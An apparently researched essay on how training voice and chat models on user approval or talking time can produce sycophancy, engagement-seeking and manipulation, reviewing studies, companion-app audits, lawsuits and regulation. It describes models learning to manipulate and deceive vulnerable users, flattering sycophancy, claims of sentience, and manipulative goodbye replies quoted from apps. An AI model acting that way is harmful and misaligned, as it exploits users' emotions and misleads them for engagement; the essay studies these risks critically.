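None of this shows that people were harmed. Warm models made people feel better right after a conversation, and over the month they left emotional and social health no better or worse than cold models did. The increase in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something pleasant without being dependent on it. The trial also set how often people talked and roughly for how long, so it can't show whether warmth increases use.

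OpenAI's data show how easily voice could be blamed for tendencies its users already had. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the speech-to-speech Advanced Voice Mode. In a preliminary sample, most signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection, appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

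In the randomised trial, however, voice didn't clearly produce more of these signs than text. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. In the preliminary sample, the signs were also slightly more common with the older Standard Voice Mode than with Advanced Voice Mode. The older mode was a cascade and couldn't detect tone, so responding to tone is unlikely to explain the difference between voice and text. The newer mode had only just launched, though, and people may not have been used to it.

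A small group accounted for most of the emotional use. Most heavy users showed signs of it in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while some in the top tenth showed them in more than half. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of use, these signs stayed flat or declined for most and increased for a small minority. If warm voices made nearly everyone more attached over time, the signs should have increased for more heavy users.

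The trial gives some reason to worry about the heaviest users. The tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most became less sociable and more dependent, and the most common condition among them was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. But people who were less sociable to begin with also used it slightly more, so low sociability probably led to some of the heavier use. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

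### Approval as a training signal

The clearest evidence that a developer has trained on users' approval comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the text model behind ChatGPT at the time, and then withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that the problem went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". An angry caller might well feel understood by such replies.

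OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to the company's overreliance on short-term feedback. The follow-up, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

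OpenAI never published an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes, and it offered its account as an early assessment. The thumbs reward may therefore have been only one of several causes. The episode is still good evidence for the third premise, because OpenAI confirmed that it had put users' approval directly into the reward.

It also shows that approval can influence a model after training. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users responded well in A/B tests, which compare a small group given the new version with everyone else. OpenAI says these tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

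Usage can therefore affect which model people get even if it is never part of the reward. Given the spread in Fang and colleagues' data, a test with about 300 people per version could detect the 0.60 extra minutes for the engaging voice. A company that always released the more-used version would be selecting for longer conversations, even if nobody had trained the model to prolong them.

Training a model on users' ratings also rewards different behaviour from training it on how much they use it. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial gradually became less enthusiastic about warm models, so ratings collected after a month would favour warmth less than first impressions do. If satisfaction were judged by use, the 23% who liked the model less but wanted it more could be counted as satisfied. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help only if the company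 measures it by something other than whether people keep using the model.

### What voice developers reward

OpenAI's account concerns a text model, and it is less clear how the company trains its voices. OpenAI and Google both advertise voices that adapt their tone to the speaker. Training with a rubric, paid raters or customer satisfaction data could each produce that behaviour, so the advertising doesn't show whether the companies trained their voices on approval or usage.

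Published research on voice models describes its rewards more openly. Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues all scored replies automatically, and none of their rewards included thumbs ratings, conversation length or return visits.

So no one has shown that these methods make a model seek engagement, and their rewards don't directly encourage it. The third premise is false for the methods as they stand, but it could become true if a company added data from its own users. That would be a natural step, since a company can collect such data at scale without hiring anyone.

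Automatic judges still partly reflect approval, because developers choose them for their agreement with people's ratings of single exchanges. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth has its greatest advantage in single exchanges. Yang and colleagues' rubric limits the effect by marking down unprompted emotion.

### What a small bonus for talking time does

Whether training favours longer conversations depends on how the signals combine. Suppose a developer adds a bonus for talking time to a judge's score for fit. Reply A has a fit score of 4.5 and leads to 2 more minutes of talk. Reply B has a score of 4.2 and leads to 6. The table shows the total for different bonuses:

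| Bonus per minute | Reply A | Reply B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.20 | A |
| 0.05 | 4.60 | 4.50 | A |
| 0.075 | 4.65 | 4.65 | Tie |
| 0.10 | 4.70 | 4.80 | B |

With a bonus of 0.10 points a minute, B scores 4.8 to A's 4.7, although B suits the speaker less well. B overtakes A once the bonus exceeds 0.075, which is A's lead in fit (0.3 points) divided by B's extra time (4 minutes). A developer could easily set the bonus above that without noticing, since 0.10 looks small beside a five-point scale.

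GRPO makes the problem worse because it rescales the scores within each group. In a group with four replies like A and four like B, the totals have a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so each A reply gets an advantage of −1 and each B reply +1. Without the bonus, these advantages would be reversed. B's lead of 0.1 points therefore pushes the model towards B as hard as A's original lead of 0.3 would have pushed it towards A.

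An even smaller bonus can determine what the model learns when replies tie on fit. Suppose all eight replies get a 5 for fit, but four lead to 2 more minutes and four lead to 6. Without a bonus, the model learns nothing from the group. With a bonus of 0.001 points a minute, the totals are 5.002 and 5.006, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. Most software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which weakens this effect slightly.

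Ties on whole-number scores become more common as the model improves. If half of all replies get a 5, all eight replies in a group rarely do, but if 90% get a 5, all eight do in 43% of groups. The bonus might look harmless early in training, but training would later depend increasingly on talking time, even though the developer had never changed the bonus.

The example leaves out how hard it is to tell which reply caused a longer conversation. Many other things affect how long people stay, such as a bus arriving. If the extra minutes were pure chance, the bonus would push the model in random directions and mostly waste training. It would cause a steady drift only if some kinds of reply reliably lead to longer conversations.

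A longer conversation can be better or worse for the caller. Reply B might have helped a grieving caller say something they had needed to say for weeks, or it might have left out the phone number they wanted, so that they had to ask again. Both would increase talking time, so it is a poor measure of benefit even when nobody is trying to exploit users.

### Training on simulated users' feedback

The most direct test of the fourth premise is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which used reinforcement learning to train text models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately.

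The reward falls when a model manipulates people who would object and rises when it manipulates the vulnerable few, so a model that can tell them apart does best by manipulating only the vulnerable. This also makes the behaviour hard to find. Average ratings would look fine, and a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect about two with vulnerable users and have a 13% chance of seeing none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

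Because the users were simulated, the result shows what a model can learn from feedback that can be gamed, but not how often real feedback can be gamed this way. The GPT-4o update five months later provides partial evidence on that question. It used real approval data along with other changes, and the updated model pleased people in harmful ways. This behavior was obvious enough that users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update. A change that affected only a few isolated people would probably not have led to so many complaints.

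Kirk and colleagues found that newer models tend to be more relationship-seeking, which fits the argument. They had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain why current models are so sociable. Developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose, and the trend alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

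### Longer conversations without engagement data

A model could also learn to prolong conversations from a judge that has no information about their length. It could do this by ending replies with questions, which invite another turn. In Yang and colleagues' table of example dialogues, five of the eight replies end with a question. Some of these questions are clearly useful, such as asking the angry resident what worries them about the mall, but others are optional, such as offering to suggest brands of gym clothes.

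Those replies are illustrations rather than training data, but an LLM wrote the replies the model learned from, and it may have ended them with questions too. If the judge also treats a closing question as a sign of interest in the user, GRPO would reinforce it. Feng and colleagues' text system similarly asked more clarifying questions after its emotion and task training, including at least once when the participant had already finished.

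A developer could check for engagement-seeking by giving the model requests that need no follow-up, such as asking for the time of the last train, before and after GRPO. If the share of replies to those requests that end with a question rises, the judge is rewarding the model for prolonging conversations.

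## When emotional responsiveness becomes manipulation

A model that ends its replies with needless questions is seeking engagement, but it isn't necessarily manipulating anyone. Suppose a user tells a voice assistant "I should go now" and then stays for another ten minutes. The assistant may have said something interesting. It may have given them a reason to stay that they could weigh, such as that the concert tickets they wanted go off sale at midnight. It may have comforted them with a gentle voice when they were upset. Or it may have sounded so hurt that they felt guilty about leaving, which most people would call manipulation. Engagement measures only how long they stayed, so it is the same in all four cases.

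### What makes an influence manipulative

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main definitions of manipulation and the objections to each.

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, but it is either too narrow or too broad for judging voice models, depending on how strictly it is read. Read strictly, it covers hypnosis and the popular picture of subliminal advertising but leaves out guilt trips, because a person being guilt-tripped is still reasoning. Almost no voice model would count as manipulative on this reading. Read loosely, it covers any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Every warm reply from a voice model would then be manipulative too, since a tone of voice seldom gives a reason for anything.

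Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Their definition fits voices well, since few callers could tell that an assistant's pitch had dropped. But it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people call manipulative even though they are easy to notice.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause. By this definition, comforting someone usually isn't manipulation, because a calmer state often suits the situation better than panic does.

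The faulty-emotion account has trouble explaining manipulation through pressure. A teenager who nags for a phone until a parent gives in may not have caused any false belief or unsuitable feeling. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this kind of account the most influential, but argues that it fails in the cases that matter most. Some philosophers respond by counting both trickery and pressure as manipulation. Noggle's later version treats both as ways of causing mistakes, with pressure leading people to act against their better judgement.

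### Testing the definitions on a voice

The table applies the definitions to four cases, using the loose version of the bypassing account:

| Case | Bypasses reasoning? | Hidden? | Faulty emotion? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow, soothing voice for a panicking caller who smells gas | Yes | Often | Only if the caller feels safe enough to stay indoors | No |
| A hurt tone when a user says goodbye | Yes | No | Yes, if the user has done nothing to feel guilty about | Yes |
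| A lowered, intimate voice before a purchase offer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it creates trust that the seller hasn't earned | Little |
| A synthetic sigh | Yes | No | Depends on what the user takes it to mean | Only if it asks something of the user |

The soothing voice is the best argument against using hiddenness as the test for manipulation. A caller who learned afterwards that the voice had slowed down to calm them would probably be grateful. The hurt goodbye is manipulative even though the user notices it immediately. The faulty-emotion account, extended to include pressure, explains both cases better than the other accounts do.

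The purchase offer is harder, because salespeople also dress well and speak pleasantly. A variant of the bypassing idea helps here. Jason Hanna and Moti Gorin have each suggested that manipulation makes people respond less well to the reasons they have. A developer could test for this by having different voices make the same good and bad offers, with identical words. In these invented results, each figure is the share of callers who accept:

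| Voice | Good offer | Bad offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Intimate | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Clear and lively | 55% | 10% | 45 points |

Both altered voices increase sales, but the lively one helps people notice good deals, while the intimate one mostly gets them to accept bad ones. Sales figures alone would not show this difference. The test needs an agreed standard for what counts as a bad offer, which is easy to set when the same book is cheaper elsewhere but much harder when the product is companionship.

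### What a voice adds to persuasion

The best evidence that tone alone can persuade comes from human speakers. In *How the Voice Persuades* (2020), Alex Van Zant and Jonah Berger found that people who tried to persuade by changing how they spoke influenced listeners' attitudes and choices. These speakers tended to be louder and to vary their volume more, which made them sound confident. Their attempts worked even when listeners detected them, which is another reason not to define manipulation as hidden influence.

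Recent experiments show that AI can be very persuasive, but they don't isolate the effect of voice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, even though some of them competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI can therefore persuade people without a voice, and adding one might make it much more persuasive or barely change the result.

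*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured purchases by 2,012 people in five experimental conditions. The share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% across the conditions, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Testing the effect of an intimate voice would require a similar experiment that kept the words the same and changed only the delivery. No such study of an AI voice seems to exist yet.

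### When a reward produced the behaviour

A salesperson who lowers their voice before an offer usually does so on purpose. A voice model might do the same because replies in that tone scored well during GRPO, even though nobody asked for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm tries variations of a platform and keeps those that increase some target, such as engagement. The algorithm could end up using techniques that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them.

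Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether the method shows them reasons to do what it gets them to do. Marcia Baron likewise argues that recklessness about the means is enough, when combined with an aim of getting one's way. Klenk's definition avoids two problems. If manipulation requires intent, the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, which seems wrong because the user's guilt and lost time are the same either way. If manipulation requires no state of mind at all, it becomes hard to explain what anyone did wrong.

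These accounts apply to developers more easily than to models. GRPO compares scores and has no information about why a tone raised them, so a developer who doesn't check is using the method without regard for how it works. Checking was perhaps optional when nobody knew what such training could do. But Williams and Carroll's models learned to single out vulnerable simulated users, and OpenAI withdrew an update it had partly trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a developer can no longer reasonably call the result unforeseeable.

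Carelessness is also easier to prove than intent. An auditor can ask what the reward measured and whether the team checked, before release, if the model sounded hurt when users said goodbye. The answers determine how much blame the developer deserves, but whether a particular reply manipulates people is better judged by its effect on them, as in the test with good and bad offers.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

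Some text chatbots act hurt when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps that offer AI friends or partners. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers classified them.

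Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, so the share across all six was 31%.

The team then tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute chat with an AI companion, 1,161 people said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with the neutral reply made plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

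| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | n/a | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
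| Says that it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages, and the comparison group sent almost none. The strongest tactic added 82 seconds to the time people stayed. People in a paid study may also have stayed for reasons that wouldn't apply at home.

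Why users stayed matters more than how long they stayed. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra use, and enjoyment explained none. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. In these, 75% of the users had said again that they wanted to leave, and about 43% were being polite to the chatbot.

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral goodbye, so a company that tracked only usage and cancellations would conclude that the reply was harmless. But when researchers asked, people rated it as more manipulative, which suggests that developers should ask users whether replies feel manipulative.

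The audit doesn't establish why the apps behave this way. If they had been optimising each reply to a goodbye to keep users on the app longer, the most effective tactic should have been the most common, but complaints about leaving too soon were twice as common as that tactic. On three of the apps, the team picked popular characters, some of which may be designed to be clingy.

Both the audit and the experiments used text. In speech, an assistant could say "Goodbye, take care" in a hurt voice, and a reviewer reading the transcript would find nothing wrong. An experiment could combine neutral or needy words with a neutral or hurt voice. About 110 people for each of the four combinations would be enough to detect an effect on time spent as large as the one for needy words in text (0.38 standard deviations).

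### Whether a synthetic sigh deceives

When a friend sighs at bad news, the sigh is evidence of how they feel, partly because people don't fully control it. A voice model may sigh because listeners or an automatic judge gave higher ratings to replies with sighs. Nobody knows whether such a model feels anything, but the training would favour the sigh either way. If a sigh is equally likely with or without a feeling behind it, hearing one is not evidence for or against a feeling.

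This is the best argument that the sigh is deceptive. It invites users to believe that the model is sad, but the sound isn't evidence of sadness, and the developer has no grounds for the belief. Telling users once that they are talking to an AI may not help much, because they could accept this and still hear sadness in the voice.

The best counterargument is that deception requires a false belief, and many users don't form one. People don't think that an audiobook narrator is grieving, and they accept "I'm sorry to hear that" from a call-centre worker who says it all day. Shlomo Cohen, one of the philosophers in the encyclopedia entry, regards many small influences of this kind as a social lubricant and doesn't think they are typically bad. A subdued voice can also truthfully convey that the system has registered bad news. A flat voice isn't neutral, because it can sound indifferent.

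Every voice has some emotional effect, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever effect the developer likes. Advocates of nudges, small design changes that steer people's choices, similarly argue that every presentation steers people somehow. The encyclopedia entry answers that some bumping is unavoidable on a crowded train, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

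A more useful distinction is between attitudes towards the user and signs of the system's own suffering. A reassuring or attentive voice implies something modest, which the rest of the reply can support. A sob or a catch in the voice implies that the system is in distress, and it is most harmful when the system also asks for something, such as for the user to stay longer. EchoChat's "Ugh" about the neighbour's building site falls between the two, but it responds to the user's problem and comes with no request.

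### The Gavalas lawsuit

The most relevant lawsuit about a voice mode is against Google. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025, filed it in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit after Gemini allegedly convinced a man*, a dangerous escalation began after he turned on Gemini Live, Google's voice mode, and upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could respond to emotion in his voice. The complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, alleges that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency".

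These are allegations, and Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Tech Times' *Google's Gemini AI Sued After Family Claims Chatbot Pushed Man Toward Suicide* (2026) reports that in the complaint, the family also blames persistent memory, which let Gemini recall earlier conversations. The voice mode, the memory and the new model all arrived within a few months, so even if the account is accurate, the order of events can't show how much the voice contributed.

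The alleged deception also went far beyond tone. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* reports the claim that Gemini described itself as fully sentient and dismissed Gavalas's question about whether it was all role play. If so, the words would have been deceptive in any voice. A responsive voice could have made them more convincing, but testing that would again require comparing the same words spoken in different ways.

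### Where three laws draw the line

The European Union, China and California each regulate some of this behaviour. The table shows how their rules would probably apply to the four cases:

| Case | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | China's 2026 measures | California's companion chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing voice during panic | Allowed | Required for extreme emotional swings | No rule on tone |
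| Hurt tone at a goodbye | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned if it obstructs the user from leaving | No rule on tone |
| Intimate voice before an offer | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned if psychological manipulation leads to a harmful, unreasonable decision | No rule on tone |
| Synthetic sigh | Not banned by itself | Provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI | Disclosure if a reasonable person would think it was human |

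Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, or that have this effect. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because the effect is enough, the ban can apply even if the developer didn't aim to distort anyone's behaviour. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because it can game human feedback.

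The article doesn't prescribe a training reward, but fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, so a careful developer would check whether training had favoured tones that lead callers into costly decisions. The article would not cover small harms to many people. If the most effective farewell added 82 seconds to each of a million goodbyes, users would lose about 22,800 hours in total without any one user suffering significant harm. The Act's separate rules on inferring emotion don't fill this gap, because they concern what a system detects.

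Five Chinese government bodies issued measures on human-like AI interaction in April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the measures took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, shows that they cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, including by voice. Providers may not pander to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that damage the users' interests.

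Several articles bear directly on a voice reward:

- Article 10 forbids making dependence, or control of the user's psychology, a goal of the service. A bonus for talking time could come close to this if longer use reflected dependence.
- Article 11 requires a safety assessment of synthetic data used to train a model, and Yang and colleagues' examples were entirely synthetic speech.
- Article 13 requires a calming response when a provider finds that a user is having extreme emotional swings, so a reward for mirroring those emotions would work against the law.
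- Article 16 generally requires separate consent before a provider trains on sensitive personal data from conversations, which would limit the use of recordings of distressed callers.
- Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice, and forbids continuing the conversation to prevent it.

The exit rule is the easiest to turn into a reward, because a developer could give the lowest score to any reply that tries to prolong a conversation after a goodbye. This would penalize "one more thing" but might miss "Take care" said in a hurt voice, because the service does stop afterward. The measures also exclude customer service that involves no continuing emotional interaction, so they wouldn't cover a shop's voice assistant that used an intimate tone in a single sales call. In City-Yuwa's translation, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan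 where there is harm to life or health. Those fines alone wouldn't deter a large company, but regulators can also order the service to stop.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. It also excludes stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to cause an emotional response. Training such a speaker to respond warmly to a sad voice could therefore bring it under the law.

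Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes one such claim from November 2026, over a 13-year-old's exchanges with Gemini on a school laptop, though it doesn't present voice as part of the case.

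The law's crisis protocol matters most for voice rewards, because a model trained only to sound comforting might soothe a suicidal caller without referring them to help. The law doesn't mention tone and has no general ban on manipulation. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use. That requirement would have applied directly to a reward for talking time, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

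## How developers test for and train against emotional reliance

Since California's law doesn't restrict rewards for talking time, developers in the United States mostly write their own rules on emotional reliance. Emotional reliance means depending on a system for emotional support in a way that harms a person's wellbeing or other relationships. OpenAI noticed the risk when it tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024. One user told the model, "This is our last day together" (AllSides, 2024). Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* quotes the company's promise to study how audio might encourage such attachment. OpenAI has since published detailed aims, but it has tested them mostly on text.

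### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how the company wants its models to behave, forbids models from pursuing goals of their own, such as raising OpenAI's revenue. Its examples don't include engagement. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same section as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", a standard that requires someone to judge which time is beneficial.

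In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. It has the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, so neither users nor companies that build apps on OpenAI's models may override it.

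OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec. The document describes intended behaviour but not training methods, so readers can't tell from it whether a reward includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion. Claude may give emotional support, but should also care whether the person has other sources of it. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard is sensible but hard to reward, because a judge's score for a single exchange can't reflect what the speaker would endorse later.

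### Tests that use text

OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default text model in October 2025 to respond better to distress and reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote a guide that separates healthy use from concerning use, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, and used it to train the model and measure the result.

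The reported improvement depends heavily on who graded the replies:

| Grader | Comparison | Reduction in unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, on over 1,000 difficult conversations | October GPT-5 with August GPT-5 | 95% |
| OpenAI's own estimate from live use | October GPT-5 with August GPT-5 | About 80% |
| Clinicians, on a sample of 507 | October GPT-5 with GPT-4o | 42% |

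The 95% drop in unacceptable replies comes from the scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI built the test around cases its earlier models had handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. OpenAI also used its own standard for both training and testing, much as Yang and colleagues tested their voice model with a judge similar to the one used to train it.

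The clinicians' 42% is the most independent figure, but it covers more than the October update. OpenAI had already claimed that the first GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. If that claim was true, the update alone achieved less than 42% by the clinicians' standard. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% mainly reflects how closely the model follows OpenAI's guide.

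OpenAI's example of a good reply shows how hard it is to support users without encouraging reliance. A user says they prefer talking to AI over people. The model answers that it can add to what people give the user but not replace it, and that the user deserves connection with others. It also says it is available at any time, and ends by asking why these conversations feel easier. A clinician might ask the same question, but it also invites the user to keep talking to the model.

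None of these tests appears to use speech. OpenAI's newer suite for checking compliance with the Model Spec also consists of written prompts, and a model grades the answers using a short rubric from OpenAI. Reliance usually develops over many conversations, which makes it harder to test for. OpenAI has worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but that work covers self-harm and harm to others.

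### Tests that use speech

GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, replaced the models behind Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two tests of reliance for them. One uses recordings from users who agreed to share their conversations. In the other, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them into speech. The table gives the share of acceptable replies:

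| Test | Model | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' recordings | Full size | 88% | 82% |
| Real users' recordings | Mini | 78% | 78% |
| Synthetic speech | Full size | 72% | 91% |
| Synthetic speech | Mini | 72% | 89% |

The new models did much better on the synthetic prompts but no better on the real ones. OpenAI attributes this to real users being more ambiguous, having longer histories with the model and pushing it more persistently, which are probably typical of people who have come to rely on it. Both new models also performed worst on reliance among the six categories in the real-user test.

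The drop from 88% to 82% isn't statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't give the number of recordings, but a drop of that size would be significant at the usual 5% threshold with more than about 270 independent replies per model. The test is therefore probably small enough to miss a real decline of several points.

It is also unclear how much either test covers the voice, whether the user's or the model's. For the real recordings, OpenAI describes transcribing the audio, generating a reply and then evaluating it. If the model received the transcript, it had no access to the user's tone. The synthetic prompts reached the model as speech, but OpenAI doesn't mention varying the emotion in them. It also doesn't name the grader or mention scoring how the replies sound, so a goodbye spoken in a hurt tone might pass.

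Internal and external testers also spent several rounds trying to provoke bad behaviour, including emotional reliance and manipulation. OpenAI says its fixes held up but gives no figures.

### Rewarding how people feel later

OpenAI says that since the 2025 sycophancy update, it has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. Using later wellbeing as a training reward would take extra steps, because GRPO needs a score for each of eight replies, but a user hears only one and might not answer a survey until a week later. The developer would have to collect later wellbeing ratings from consenting users, train a reward model to predict them from the conversation, and use the predictions as scores.

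In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained text assistants to advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses, and showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating. These assistants served users better than ones trained on immediate ratings. A bad purchase becomes obvious fairly quickly, but a voice's effect on someone's loneliness is slower and probably much smaller. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional and social health between people who talked to warm text models for a month and people who talked to cold ones.

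If one style of voice changed users' wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, detecting the change would take about 6,300 people per version. Measuring users' wellbeing later is therefore more promising as a way to check whole versions before release than as a way to score single replies. Nobody appears to have tried either with a voice model.

A model could also raise later ratings without helping anyone. If unhappy users leave and stop answering surveys, the average goes up. People who depend on the model may feel fine as long as they can use it. Developers could detect some of these problems by following up with users who left and asking current users about their contact with friends.

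### Keeping approval and usage data out

Developers can keep approval and usage data out of the reward, as the published voice projects already do. No one has trained the same voice model with and without such data, so the benefit is plausible but has not been measured.

Excluding the data from training isn't enough if approval or use still decides which version the company releases, or which automatic judge it chooses.

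Leaving user ratings out of the score has a drawback, because users notice faults that a rubric misses. OpenAI says that a March 2026 update to ChatGPT's tone and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback. Thirteen days later, another update reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI doesn't explain where that phrasing came from. A reasonable compromise would be to use complaints to find bad replies, have people work out what went wrong, and correct the rubric, without turning the ratings into a score.

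### Requiring accuracy before warmth counts

EchoChat's gated reward gives no credit for later reasoning if the model has misread the speaker. A developer could similarly reward warmth only when the reply is true. Wang and colleagues tested gates only on reasoning, so gating warmth on accuracy is an untested proposal.

In this example, a caller asks when a biopsy result is due and whether to worry. The scores in the table are invented, and accuracy and warmth have equal weight. In the last column, warmth counts only if accuracy is at least 0.8.

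| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly promises that all will be well | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Plainly explains when the result is due | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sympathises and gives no information | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The gate ranks the reply with the false promise below the one with the plain explanation. But the evasive reply still ranks first, because a reply without facts contains no errors. The judge would also need a list of what the caller asked for, and would have to mark down replies that don't address it. Flattery would remain a problem, since a claim like "you're handling this so well" is hard to check.

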